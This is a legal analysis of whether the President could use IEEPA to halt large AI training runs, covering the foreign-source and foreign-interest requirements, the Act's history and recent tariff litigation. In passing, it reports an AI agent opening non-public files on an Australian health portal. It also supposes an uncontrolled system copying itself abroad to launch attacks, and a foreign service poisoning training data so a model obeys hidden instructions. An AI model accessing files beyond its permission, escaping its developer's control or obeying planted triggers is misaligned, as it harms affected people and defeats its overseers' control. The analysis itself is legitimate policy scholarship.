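# Could IEEPA Be Used to Halt AI Training in the United States? The Foreign-Threat and Foreign-Interest Requirements

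## What IEEPA allows and what an order to halt AI training would have to do

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 United States law that gives the President power over economic dealings with foreign countries and their nationals during a declared national emergency. American sanctions policy centres on it. In a Congressional Research Service study, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) counted 69 emergencies that presidents had declared under the law by mid-January 2024, 39 of which were still in force. The oldest dates from 1979, when Iran held American embassy staff hostage.

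Whether a President could use IEEPA against American AI companies is a newer question. A training run is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that produces an AI model. A President who thought the largest runs too dangerous, and didn't want to wait for a new statute, would need to find the power to stop them in an existing one. IEEPA is tempting because it is quick and broad, but two of its conditions fit a domestic halt badly. The threat must have its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States, and the law's main power covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Supreme Court has recently rejected one broad use of the law: in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, it held that IEEPA does not authorise the President to impose tariffs.

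### From threat to penalty

The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977) sets the first condition in 50 U.S.C. § 1701. The President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with the foreign source just described, and declare a national emergency with respect to it. The President may then use IEEPA's powers only to deal with that threat, and must make a new declaration before using them to deal with a new one.

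The President declares the emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which sets the general procedure for emergencies. He must send the declaration to Congress at once, publish it in the Federal Register (the government's daily gazette) and name the statutes he means to use. IEEPA also requires him to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report to it immediately afterwards. The report must cover the circumstances, why they amount to a threat from abroad, which powers he will use, why he thinks them necessary, and any foreign countries concerned. He must then report again every six months.

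Little of this slows an order down. *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977), the House Committee on International Relations' report on the bill that became IEEPA, explains that the President may act before filing his report when circumstances require prompt action.

Ending an emergency is harder than starting one. The President can end it or let it lapse by not renewing it at its anniversary. Congress originally kept a power to end it by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. After the Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress substituted a joint resolution, which a President can veto. Casey and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, no emergency under the National Emergencies Act had ended without the President's assent. A six-month halt on training would end before the emergency's first anniversary, so the President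 would not need to renew the emergency to complete it.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes and enforces most IEEPA rules. It usually acts by blocking property. It names a person or organisation under an order, a step called designation, and from then on nobody may deal in their property without a licence. The owner keeps title to the property. IEEPA also lets the President prescribe definitions, which matters because presidents had earlier stretched a related law by redefining its terms.

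IEEPA sets the maximum civil penalty for a violation at $250,000 or twice the value of the underlying transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC (2025) raised the fixed amount to $377,700 to account for inflation, effective 15 January 2025. That amount still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) attributes the cancellation to the government shutdown, which left statisticians without an October 2025 price index. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

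The fixed civil penalty would be trivial for an AI company, but a penalty of twice the transaction's value might not be. A company that paid $200 million for computing time for a forbidden run could face a civil penalty of up to $400 million. If it used machines it already owned, it is unclear what transaction the penalty would be based on, and the main deterrent would then be prison terms for executives.

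### The three powers in section 1702

Section 1702(a)(1) lists what the President may do once the emergency exists. It has three lettered parts, which concern payments, property and confiscation.

The payments power, in part (A), covers transactions in foreign exchange and the import or export of currency or securities. It also covers transfers of credit and payments through banks, but only to the extent that a foreign country or national has an interest in the transfer.

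The main power is the property power in part (B). It lets the President investigate, block during an investigation, regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit certain conduct. That conduct includes acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting property, dealing in it, and exercising any right over it. He may apply any of these actions to any of this conduct, but only if the conduct concerns "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest" and the person or the property is subject to American jurisdiction. *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* reprints this wording for the 119th Congress, which sits until January 2027.

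The power to confiscate property, in part (C), is much narrower. Congress added it in 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. It applies only while the country is fighting in armed hostilities, or after a foreign state or foreign nationals have attacked it. The government does take title under this part, but only to property of foreigners who the President determines planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. Casey and colleagues found only one use of it, in March 2003, when President George W. Bush confiscated blocked property of the Iraqi government to pay for reconstruction in Iraq.

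Two supporting provisions of IEEPA would help a President trying to stop a training run. The first lets the President require any person to keep records and provide information, under oath, about transactions within IEEPA's powers or property with a foreign interest. The second protects people from liability in court for acting, or failing to act, in good-faith reliance on an IEEPA order. A company that rents out computers could therefore cut off a customer mid-contract without owing damages if a valid order required it.

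Section 1702(b) excludes some subjects from the President's authority under IEEPA, including personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, informational materials and ordinary travel.

### What Congress removed in 1977

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, from which IEEPA derives, once served as the legal basis for halting an ordinary domestic business nationwide, so its history is directly relevant to halting AI training.

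Congress passed the 1917 act for the First World War. Section 5(b) let the President control foreign exchange, exports of gold and transfers of credit abroad, but exempted credit for transactions wholly within the United States. On 6 March 1933, two days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt cited that section when he closed every bank in the country for four days. The country was at peace, and most of the suspended business was domestic. President Hoover's Attorney General had considered the same idea shortly before and found only a "shoe string" of legal support for it.

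Congress gave the order legal backing within three days by passing the Emergency Banking Relief Act. The House had no printed copies of the bill, so it debated a draft that the Speaker read aloud, for 38 minutes. The act approved what Roosevelt had done, extended section 5(b) to any national emergency that a President declared, and dropped the exemption for domestic transactions.

Roosevelt went further in August 1941. He wanted the Federal Reserve to restrict consumer credit to curb inflation. Section 5(b) covered "banking institutions", so he treated shops that sold household goods on credit as such. Congress ratified that too. Later presidents used the section to impose embargoes and limit American investment abroad, and the government eventually relied on it in court to defend President Nixon's 1971 import surcharge.

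In the 1970s, a Senate special committee reported that the country had been in a continuous state of emergency since March 1933 and that at least 470 significant emergency statutes were in force. Congress responded by passing the National Emergencies Act in 1976. In 1977 it limited the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and passed IEEPA to cover emergencies short of war.

Explaining the change in House Report 95-459, the House Committee on International Relations called the old section "essentially an unlimited grant of authority", at home as well as abroad. It wanted to confine the new powers to international economic transactions, and said the bill left out authority "to regulate purely domestic transactions or to respond to purely domestic circumstances". The committee also listed four wartime powers that IEEPA does not contain: taking title to foreign property, regulating purely domestic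 transactions, regulating gold or bullion, and seizing records. A footnote gave two examples of domestic transactions, the hoarding of gold by American citizens and the extension of consumer credit by American businesses. The Senate committee made the same point in its report. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the list in a footnote to *Regan v. Wald* (1984), a case about travel to Cuba under the older act.

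This is strong evidence that IEEPA does not authorize a domestic halt, but it is not conclusive. The committee report is not law, and the phrase "purely domestic" does not appear in IEEPA. The *Regan* footnote described IEEPA only in passing, in a case about a different question. The committee also said it wanted the powers to be broad and flexible enough for unforeseen contingencies.

In the old section 5(b), the clause on bank transfers had no foreign limit, and a neighbouring phrase covered the hoarding of gold. Both of the committee's examples rested on that wording. In IEEPA, Congress deleted the gold phrase and limited the bank clause to transfers involving a foreign interest. The property clause already had a foreign-interest limit, which Congress kept unchanged. A government lawyer could therefore argue that once a foreigner has some interest in the property, the transaction is not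 "purely" domestic and the committee's exclusion does not apply. The developers' lawyers would answer that Congress was trying to end domestic control and cannot have meant to allow it whenever a foreigner owns a small share of the property. The case for or against a halt depends largely on which reading a court would accept.

### An example order and an example developer

The example order used here would bar developers in the United States, for six months, from any training run that uses more than 10^26 operations. A developer is a company that trains its own large AI models, and operations are the individual arithmetic steps of the computation. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that number.

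The example developer has these features:

- It is a Delaware corporation.
- A Gulf state's investment fund holds 8% of it, and a Japanese company holds 12%.
- It trains partly in its own data centre and partly in data centres that it rents from cloud providers, companies that sell computing power. The chips came from a foreign manufacturer.
- It earns 30% of its revenue from customers abroad.

Suppose this company starts a training run in its own data centre, on machines it bought last year. No money crosses a border and no securities change hands, so the government can't use the payments power. It could confiscate property only if there were a war or an attack and the property's foreign owner had taken part in it. That leaves the property power, and "use" is the word in it that fits best. The government would have to write the halt as a ban on using certain property, and identify the property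 and the foreigner who has an interest in it.

The property could be the chips, the data centre, the unfinished model or, more ambitiously, the whole company. The foreign interest could belong to the Gulf fund, the Japanese shareholder, the foreign customers or the chip manufacturer. Some of these pairings look weak. For example, a manufacturer that has sold its chips outright and been paid in full has no obvious interest left in them. The government's case is not much stronger if the company rents its chips. Renting adds a contract, but if the cloud provider is also American, the contract is between two American companies and all the machines are in the United States.

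The example order applies to every developer in the country, including any with no foreign shareholder, customer or supplier. The property power depends on a foreign interest in the particular property, so the order might be valid against the example developer but not against a rival with no foreign ties. The rival could then keep training while the example developer had to stop, which would undermine an order meant to stop the largest runs. Every developer would also have a reason to buy out its foreign investors.

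An indirect order would be easier to defend. Selling AI services to foreign customers is much closer to the international commerce that Congress had in mind, so a President might forbid foreign sales by any developer that trains above the limit, although the exemption for informational materials might protect those sales. Under such an order, the example developer would have to choose between 30% of its revenue and its next model. That would put real pressure on the developer but would not itself halt training, because a company with patient investors could give up the foreign revenue and keep training.

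The report to Congress would also be awkward. The President would have to explain why the circumstances amount to a threat from abroad and name any foreign countries his action concerned. He could name none, because presidents have declared emergencies without a geographic target since 1990, for example over weapons proliferation and malicious cyber activity. But most IEEPA emergencies have targeted a particular country or government, whereas the example order regulates what American companies may do with their own computers.

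### Published assessments

Lawyers and policy analysts have looked at IEEPA as a tool for AI policy, usually in surveys of existing powers. Their views range from cautious interest to quick dismissal, partly because they were considering different measures.

In a 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI listed IEEPA among five "particularly promising" authorities, alongside export controls and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry. The Institute had deliberately considered a wide range of authorities, and its short answer to whether existing law could support a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing advanced AI was "no". It thought IEEPA might support a partial licensing regime for foreign dealings. Foreign companies might have to follow safety and security measures before selling an AI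 model in the United States, and American developers might have to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. Even that depended on unsettled questions, such as whether IEEPA's exemptions for information protect the transfer of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Both examples concern sales, and neither would let the government stop a company from training a model and keeping it in the United States.

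The memorandum also describes the closest the government had come to using IEEPA on AI training itself. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would also make the providers report foreign transactions that could lead to the training of a powerful model with malicious cyber uses. Biden relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. The Institute for Law & AI noted that this use of IEEPA drew much less controversy than the same order's use of the Defense Production Act to demand reports from developers. One possible reason is that the IEEPA provisions were aimed at foreigners who rent American computers and did not cover Americans who train models on their own machines.

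The Center for American Progress offered a bolder theory in *The White House*, a 2024 chapter in a longer study of what agencies could do about AI. It proposed that the National Security Council examine whether IEEPA could apply to a "run away or dangerous" model that an American company had built and deployed at home. The threat might have its source in substantial part outside the United States if the model was trained on foreign-made semiconductors or still runs on them.

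The Center offered this as a question to explore and said its proposals needed further vetting. It is an incomplete argument for the example order because it addresses the source of the threat without separately explaining what interest a foreign country or national would have in the property. It is also very broad, since so much American equipment contains foreign parts that nearly any domestic danger involving a machine could qualify.

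Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, were the most sceptical. They wrote on 5 May 2026, after the New York Times had reported that the Trump administration was considering a "review system" for advanced models, with early government access to models that have strong cyber capabilities. In two sentences on IEEPA, they said that using it, or the Communications Act of 1934, to force American companies into such a review would take "stretched interpretations of the laws, which courts would likely not condone". They gave no detailed argument, so this is only an informed opinion. But a halt is a heavier burden than vetting, because a company can pass a review and carry on. If vetting stretches the statute too far, a six-month ban on training would be even harder to defend.

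Current federal policy also disfavors compulsion. The executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaims compulsory licensing for AI. That disclaimer is a statement of policy, and a President can replace an executive order at any time. President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order in 2025, as Ball and Frazier recount. He could drop the June disclaimer just as easily, but a new order would still need a statute to authorize it.

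## The threat must come in substantial part from outside the United States

Under section 1701(a), the President may use IEEPA only against a threat that is "unusual and extraordinary" and "has its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The President writes the description of the threat himself, but the threat behind a halt on training is awkward to describe in these terms, because people who want the largest runs stopped usually fear a system that an American company trains in the United States.

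### What the words require

Congress did not define any of these terms. The threat must be both "unusual" and "extraordinary". The House committee that reported the bill in 1977, quoted by Casey and colleagues, called emergencies "by their nature rare and brief" and distinguished them from "normal ongoing problems". Presidents have not followed this guidance, and the IEEPA emergencies up to January 2024 lasted nearly nine years on average. The adjectives would still affect how a President phrased an AI threat, because a machine that its makers cannot shut down is clearly unusual and a foreign country with a strong software industry is not.

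The foreign-source clause modifies "threat", so the danger has to originate abroad. A separate part of the same sentence covers where the harm falls, requiring a threat to the national security, foreign policy or economy of the United States. A danger that starts in Ohio and does all its damage in Europe might well threaten American foreign policy, but it would not meet the foreign-source requirement.

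The clause also concerns where the source of a threat is, not its nationality. Section 1702, on property, refers to "any foreign country or a national thereof", whereas section 1701 refers only to a source "outside the United States". A Canadian engineer working in San Francisco is a foreign national but is inside the country, while an American company's data centre in the Gulf is outside it. So the example developer's foreign shareholders, who may matter a great deal for the property power, don't by themselves mean that a threat has a source outside the United States.

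"Source" is the loosest word, because one can trace a danger to the people who intend it, the machines that carry it out, the event that sets it off or the materials it needs, and these may be in different countries.

The phrase "in whole or substantial part" covers threats that are partly domestic, and Congress did not specify what fraction must be foreign. "Substantial" ordinarily means considerable, which can be well under half. If 30% of a danger could be shown to come from abroad, a President could reasonably argue that it met this requirement.

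The same President would fail a stricter version of the test, which appears in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In the background part of the opinion, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the President must identify a threat "originating primarily" outside the United States. "Primarily" is his word, not the statute's, and it implies more than half.

Six of the nine justices, including Roberts, joined that part of the opinion, so a developer's lawyers would certainly quote it. But it probably carries little weight. The case was about whether a power to regulate imports includes a power to tax them, and the source of the threat did not affect the result. A remark that is unnecessary to the result is called a dictum, and later courts are free to depart from it. Roberts himself declined to define the limits of the President's power over imports because, he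 said, any answer to a question not at issue would be "plain dicta". Justice Gorsuch, concurring, quoted section 1701(a) with an ellipsis in place of the foreign-source clause. Neither justice was interpreting the clause. A lower court that had to interpret it would start from Congress's words, though the paraphrase might sway a judge who already thought the foreign-source requirement was weak.

### Where presidents have found a foreign source

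Presidents have read the clause broadly, most clearly in the export-control emergencies. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government license exports of sensitive goods and technology, but Congress sometimes let it lapse. Presidents had previously used the old emergency law to fill such gaps. When an earlier export act lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in force under an emergency that President Nixon had declared in 1971 over the balance of payments. Casey and colleagues recount that the House and Senate committees both cited this when they complained that presidents were stretching old emergencies to cover new purposes.

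IEEPA requires a new declaration for each new threat, so later presidents had to identify one. When the 1979 act was about to expire, Clinton (1994), in *Executive Order 12924*, identified the threat as "the unrestricted access of foreign parties to U.S. goods, technology, and technical data", together with certain boycott practices of foreign nations, "in light of the expiration" of the act. He told Congress that the expiration had made the order necessary, and he did not point to anything new that foreigners had done.

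*Executive Order 13222* (Bush, 2001) made nearly the same finding as the act was about to expire again. Bush told Congress that without controls, foreign parties "would have unrestricted access" to American products and technology (White House, 2001). Both presidents signed their orders before the act expired, relying on what foreigners would be able to do once it lapsed.

Bush's emergency remained in effect after Congress replaced the lapsed act with the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The White House's *Text of a Notice on the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2020) extended it into a twentieth year, citing a few sanctions provisions of the old act that the government still had to implement.

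These orders matter for AI because the dangerous technology was American, and Clinton and Bush treated the foreigners who might acquire it as the source of the threat. On that reading, an American model could give rise to a threat from abroad as soon as foreigners were likely to misuse it. But both orders regulated exports, which Congress had controlled by statute for years. They support a broad reading of "source" better than they support power over what Americans do with technology at home.

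Some findings mention no place. In *Executive Order 12938*, Clinton declared that the proliferation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons was an unusual and extraordinary threat, but only implied that the weapons would spread to other countries.

President Obama was more careful in 2015, when he declared the cyber emergency in Executive Order 13694. Its wording, quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, covers malicious cyber activities "originating from, or directed by persons located" outside the United States, in whole or in substantial part. An attack can qualify because it starts on foreign machines or because people abroad direct it through machines in the United States, such as a rented server in Virginia. Covering attacks directed from abroad made the order a natural basis for the later proposal that cloud providers check their foreign customers. The order does not cover an attack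 that American machines carry out with nobody abroad directing it.

In June 2025 President Trump amended the order so that the Treasury may designate only foreign persons under it. Before then, the government could in principle have named an American who took part in an attack directed from abroad. It now could not name the example developer, a Delaware corporation, unless a President signed a new order removing that limit. The limit applies only to this order and does not change the test in section 1701.

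In a 2024 law on cyber sanctions, 50 U.S.C. § 1710, Congress set limits on both nationality and location. The President may sanction "any foreign person" responsible for certain cyber activities, but only if the activities originate abroad or people located abroad direct them. Because Congress stated both conditions there, its silence about nationality in section 1701 probably means that only location matters.

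The trade emergency of April 2025 also stretched the clause. President Trump declared that "large and persistent" trade deficits had hollowed out American manufacturing and weakened critical supply chains, and he attributed them to trading partners' economic policies and imbalances in world trade. But a trade deficit needs American buyers as much as foreign sellers, so its source is mixed almost by definition. A persistent deficit also fits poorly with the requirement that the threat be unusual. His emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China had a mixed source too, since foreign supply was meeting American demand. The Supreme Court recorded these findings but rejected the tariffs on another ground, without approving or faulting the findings.

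In *Learning Resources*, the Court used presidential practice as evidence of what IEEPA means, so a government lawyer could fairly cite these orders. They suggest that a threat's source can be partly domestic, and that foreigners' access to American technology can be a source. But in each order, the government could point to foreigners who were buying, hacking, smuggling or acquiring weapons, or were about to. A danger that arises entirely inside an American data centre would be a new kind of case.

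Judges have rarely second-guessed a President's emergency declaration. But *Limits of IEEPA's Designation Authority*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists the threat's foreign source among the points a company might contest. The firm expects such challenges to become easier when the government relies on novel facts.

### Foreign theft and misuse of American models

The President's safest wording would be to declare that foreign governments and criminals will steal American models, or rent access to them, and use them against the United States. Those actors are abroad, the cyber emergency already treats such attacks as a foreign threat, and the export-control emergencies cover the broader concern about foreigners obtaining American technology. He would not have to wait for a theft, because a threat concerns the future and both Clinton and Bush acted in advance.

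The statute requires only that a substantial part of the threat's source be foreign, and a foreign thief who steals a model contributes substantially to the threat. A developer could reply that the danger lies in the model's capabilities, which Americans created, and that the thief merely moves the model. That reply is weak because the source can be partly American.

The word "unusual" gives the developer a better argument. Countries have long stolen each other's technology, and the 1977 committee did not want emergency powers used for normal, ongoing problems. The President would have to explain why the theft of these models is different, for instance because a thief could use one to design a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. If he had evidence of that, he would probably overcome the objection.

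The President would also have to limit the declaration to misuse by people abroad. Americans can misuse a model too, and their misuse has no foreign source unless someone abroad is directing it. A declaration about "misuse" in general would be easier to challenge than one about misuse by foreign intelligence services. But the narrower declaration makes a halt seem a strange response, since the government could order better security instead.

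### Competition from foreign AI programmes

If the president declared an emergency over foreign competition, the threat would be that other countries, especially China, might overtake the United States in AI and gain a military or economic advantage. The source of that threat is clearly foreign. Section 1701 covers threats to the economy as well as to national security, and President Trump's trade-deficit emergency provides a model, because he treated other governments' economic policies as the source of harm to American industry.

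The difficulty is again whether the threat is unusual and extraordinary, since national industries compete all the time. A President could answer that AI is a special case because the winner might gain a lasting military lead, which is a stronger argument than one based on a deficit in manufactured goods. But that argument is usually made for training more AI, so it would weaken the President's case for a halt.

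A President who wanted to use foreign competition to justify a halt would need an indirect argument. He could argue that foreign programmes have created a race that leads American developers to neglect safety, so the danger from American systems comes partly from abroad. This argument isn't absurd, since the trade emergency rested on a similar causal chain from foreign governments' decisions to harm inside the United States.

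American developers also compete with each other, which weakens the argument that the threat comes in substantial part from foreign programmes. If a developer is hurrying because it fears a rival in California, foreign programmes contribute little to the danger. The argument depends on whether American companies would slow down if the foreign programmes disappeared. The companies' internal plans and emails might help to answer that, but a President would probably have to declare the emergency before he could demand them, and so before he knew whether the argument was correct.

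### Dangerous AI trained abroad

A laboratory in another country might train a system that it cannot control, or that its government turns against the United States. This threat would meet the foreign-source clause on any reading of "source", since the people, the machines and the triggering event would all be abroad. American chips in the data centre would not change that. American ownership of the laboratory would not change it either, because the clause depends on where the threat originates.

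The threat would also be unusual. The most likely objection is factual. If the most capable systems are American, the President would have to explain in his report to Congress why he thinks the danger comes from weaker foreign ones. He might answer that foreign developers take fewer precautions, or that a hostile government would use a weaker system more aggressively. Either could be true, but he would need intelligence to support it.

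This is the clearest of the candidates as a legal statement, but it has the weakest connection to the example order, because stopping a training run in Texas has no obvious effect on one in another country.

### Loss of control over an American system

Most supporters of a halt worry instead that an American developer will train a system that acts against its makers' wishes and that they cannot stop. On an ordinary reading of the statute, the source of this threat is in the United States, because the company, its engineers and its computers are there.

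A 2026 incident shows how badly the clause fits threats from American AI. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software itself) belonging to the American company OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The harm in Australia came from an American source, which is the reverse of what section 1701 requires. If Australia had an identical law, its government could easily declare a foreign threat.

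The American government could argue that such incidents threaten its foreign policy from abroad, because allies may react by retaliating or withdrawing their cooperation. But that reaction is a consequence of the danger, not its source. If such reactions counted, pollution from a Michigan factory would become a foreign threat to the United States once Canada complained about it.

A President could also point to foreign inputs to the training runs, such as the foreign-made chips suggested by the Center for American Progress. He could add foreign money, because foreigners hold 20% of the example developer and supply 30% of its revenue. He could argue that if foreign customers are paying for the runs, then the runs have part of their source abroad. In support, he could cite Clinton, who in 1994 gave "the serious economic impact of foreign demand" as one of his reasons for keeping export controls.

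Few people would call a warehouse fire in Chicago a foreign threat because the matches came from Sweden. Clinton was also describing a harm done by the foreign buying itself, which might drain scarce American supplies. Foreign customers are as common as foreign parts, so under this version the clause would exclude as little as it does under the Center's. Judges are wary of such readings. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts objected to a broad meaning of "regulate" partly because it would make the other eight verbs in the property power "simply wasted ink".

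The President has a better argument based on where the machines are. A system that escaped its developer's control might copy itself to servers in other countries and launch attacks from there. Those attacks would originate outside the United States, which gives the argument some force because the clause is about place. He could define the threat from the start as attacks by escaped systems running abroad. A developer would answthat the source is the place where the system escaped, even if it later runs elsewhere. I expect most judges would prefer the developer's answer, because the order would target the training, which happens inside the United States before any escape.

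### Whether a mixed source is enough

The President's best chance of bringing American training within the clause is to describe the domestic and foreign dangers as one threat. He could declare an emergency over "the development, in the United States and abroad, of AI systems that their developers cannot control". If foreign laboratories were developing a considerable share of these systems, the threat as he described it would have its source in substantial part outside the United States.

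The text supports this argument. Congress wrote "in whole or substantial part", so it must have expected some threats to be partly domestic. Section 1701 also does not expressly require the President to set the domestic part aside when he acts. Clinton's weapons emergency shows that a President can describe a threat by its kind without giving its location, and the drug emergencies show that American conduct can account for a large part of the problem.

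But in the drug emergencies, foreign supply and American demand combine to produce a single harm, much of which would stop if the supply stopped. This declaration groups separate dangers together. An uncontrollable system in Texas would be just as dangerous if the one in Shenzhen, and every other foreign laboratory, were shut down. If grouping separate dangers were enough to meet the requirement, a President could turn domestic bank failures into a foreign threat by declaring an emergency over bank failures "in the United States and abroad".

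That would also defeat section 1701(b), which requires a new declaration for each new threat, because a broad enough label would already cover any threat that arose later. It would also restore the power to respond to domestic circumstances, which the 1977 committee said it was leaving out.

A threat with both domestic and foreign sources therefore qualifies when the foreign part helps cause the danger that the order addresses. In an older case, a court accepted evidence linking an American charity to a foreign threat. OFAC had designated the Oregon charity under IEEPA, and WilmerHale reports that the court found substantial evidence that it supported al-Qaida. The court described the charity as working much like a "branch office" of a wider international network.

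Similar evidence could exist for AI. A foreign intelligence service might plant material in a developer's training data so that the finished model would obey hidden instructions. The developer would then lose control of a system trained in the United States, and a substantial part of the threat's source would plainly be abroad. That would justify declaring an emergency over tampering with training data. It would give the President much less reason to stop developers whose data had not been tampered with, but the example order applies to every training run above 10^26 operations.

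## Whether a halt would deal with the threat, and whether courts would check

Even if a threat has a sufficiently foreign source, section 1701(b) lets the President use IEEPA's powers only "to deal with" the threat he has declared, and not "for any other purpose".

The section's other rule, that each new threat needs its own declaration, is easy to satisfy at the start, because a President can sign a declaration and an order on the same day. The rule matters more later. If he halted training because foreign spies were stealing models, and the thefts turned out to be minor, his lawyers could not then defend the same order as protection against a system that escapes its developers' control.

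### The drug tariffs and the meaning of "deal with"

In the 2025 tariff litigation, judges disagreed about what "deal with" means. President Trump had put tariffs on Canadian, Mexican and Chinese goods, saying those countries' governments were doing too little to stop drug trafficking. The tariffs began at 25% for most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% for goods from China, and they covered ordinary goods as well as drug ingredients. Twelve states challenged them in the Court of International Trade, a federal trial court that hears import disputes.

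On 28 May 2025 the Court of International Trade held the tariffs imposed over drug trafficking unlawful. It read "deal with" as requiring "a direct link between an act and the problem it purports to address". A tariff on Canadian timber makes trade more expensive until the Canadian government acts against fentanyl, but it does not intercept any of the drug. The court held that this kind of pressure did not itself deal with trafficking.

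In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*, 149 F.4th 1312, the government lost its appeal to the Federal Circuit by seven votes to four. The majority held that a power to "regulate" imports did not authorise these tariffs, so it did not decide whether they dealt with the threat from drugs.

The four dissenters did have to decide this question, and they thought the trade court was wrong. Judge Taranto wrote for them that "deal with" concerns the effect the President intends, and that the taxed goods need not cause the threat. On his reading, a measure fails only if it is so overbroad that a court can reliably infer some other purpose. He noted that Trump paused the tariffs on Canada and Mexico when they took steps against trafficking and raised those on China when it did not, which fitted the declared purpose.

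The U.S. government (2025) also told the Supreme Court that the drug tariffs dealt with the emergencies. On 20 February 2026, the Court affirmed the lower court's decision in the same case (docket, *No. 25-250*) because IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. It left the meaning of "deal with" open.

So no higher court has endorsed or overruled the trade court's reading. A developer challenging a halt would normally sue in a federal district court, since the trade court's exclusive jurisdiction concerns imports. The district judge could follow the trade court, Taranto or neither.

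The judge could also look to *United States v. Yoshida International* (1975), which upheld President Nixon's import surcharge under the Trading with the Enemy Act. The appeals court required the President's means to bear "a reasonable relation to the particular emergency". The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025) explains that the surcharge met this test because it directly affected the balance of trade, which was part of the problem over which Nixon had declared an emergency. The test is looser than the trade court's, but the Trading with the Enemy Act had no equivalent of section 1701(b). A developer could argue that Congress added that section to impose a stricter test.

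### Applying the test to the example order

A halt would best address the threat that IEEPA is least likely to cover, which is that an American company will train a system it cannot stop. Forbidding the training would prevent this for six months, but the threat probably fails the foreign-source requirement. If the declaration instead described escaped systems attacking from servers abroad, the link to training would be just as direct, and the source of the threat would be somewhat easier to call foreign.

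Theft is a more promising ground for the order. A foreign spy cannot steal a model that nobody has trained, so the order would directly prevent some thefts, though it would not protect existing models. A developer with excellent security might compare itself to the timber importer and argue that its training has nothing to do with the threat. The comparison is imperfect, because timber poses no drug risk, while almost any powerful new model would be worth stealing. The order would probably satisfy both readings of "deal with".

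Section 1701(b) does not require the President to choose the mildest effective measure, so a halt would not be unlawful merely because better security might prevent as much theft with less disruption. But a weak explanation of the halt in his report to Congress could help a developer argue that theft was not his real concern.

The ban on "any other purpose" is a greater danger to a theft-based order. The importer Emily Ley Paper, which sued over the China tariffs in April 2025, used Trump's other statements as evidence that he had imposed the tariffs for reasons unrelated to drugs. A developer would search a President's speeches for similar evidence. If the President had spent a year warning that AI might escape human control and then declared an emergency over foreign spies, the developer would have a good argument that theft was a pretext. Even on Taranto's reading, the order's breadth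 could support that argument.

A pause would address foreign tampering with training data if developers used the time to inspect their data, but the example order does not require them to. They could wait six months and then train on the same corrupted data. The President could fix this by making inspection a condition of resuming training.

If the President cited foreign competition as the threat, he would have to show both that the race creates the danger and that a U.S. halt would slow foreign competitors. The second point depends on how foreign governments and companies would respond.

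### A halt at home in return for a halt abroad

The hardest case is one in which a President fears a system under development in another country and offers to stop American training if that country's government stops its own. The threat is clearly foreign, but it is unclear whether stopping an American company from training would deal with it.

The developer would argue that the halt is merely leverage. A training run in Shenzhen can continue whether or not one in Texas stops, so the halt works only if it persuades a foreign government to act differently. Under the trade court's reading, it would probably fail for that reason. Its link to the foreign threat is even weaker than that of the drug tariffs, because those fell on goods from the countries Trump blamed, while the halt would restrict American companies.

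The government would have a stronger case that a halt would deal with the threat if foreign developers depended on American models. Some might train their systems on an American model's answers, or copy methods that become visible only once a new model is on sale. A halt would then reduce the supply of new American models and slow foreign programmes without any bargaining. But the President would need evidence that this dependence was substantial, and would have to explain why restricting foreigners' access to the models was not enough.

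Without such evidence, the government would have to defend the bargain itself. It could distinguish a reciprocal halt from a tariff that hurts another country until its government gives in. Under a signed agreement, the foreign halt would deal with the threat, and the United States would halt in exchange. If the United States could get the agreement only by stopping first, a judge might accept that the two halts formed one response.

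The best precedent for that argument is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). President Carter froze Iranian assets under IEEPA in November 1979, during the embassy hostage crisis. In January 1981 Iran agreed to release the hostages, and the United States agreed to return Iranian assets, end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm suing Iran's atomic energy agency for unpaid bills, challenged the orders that carried out the deal.

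The Supreme Court upheld Carter's actions, holding that IEEPA authorised the President to cancel the court orders by which American creditors had secured Iranian assets, and to have those assets transferred. It described the frozen assets as a "bargaining chip". Taranto relied on this in his dissent, because Carter had been allowed to use the assets to resolve the hostage crisis even though they had not caused it. The case also supports acting before an agreement exists, since Carter froze the assets more than a year before the deal.

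But the bargaining chip in *Dames & Moore* was Iran's own property. The President was holding a hostile country's assets until it did what he wanted, which is a standard use of IEEPA. In a reciprocal halt, he would offer the other government restrictions on American companies' work. He would also have to show a foreign interest in the property those companies use, whereas nobody doubted that Iran had an interest in its own assets.

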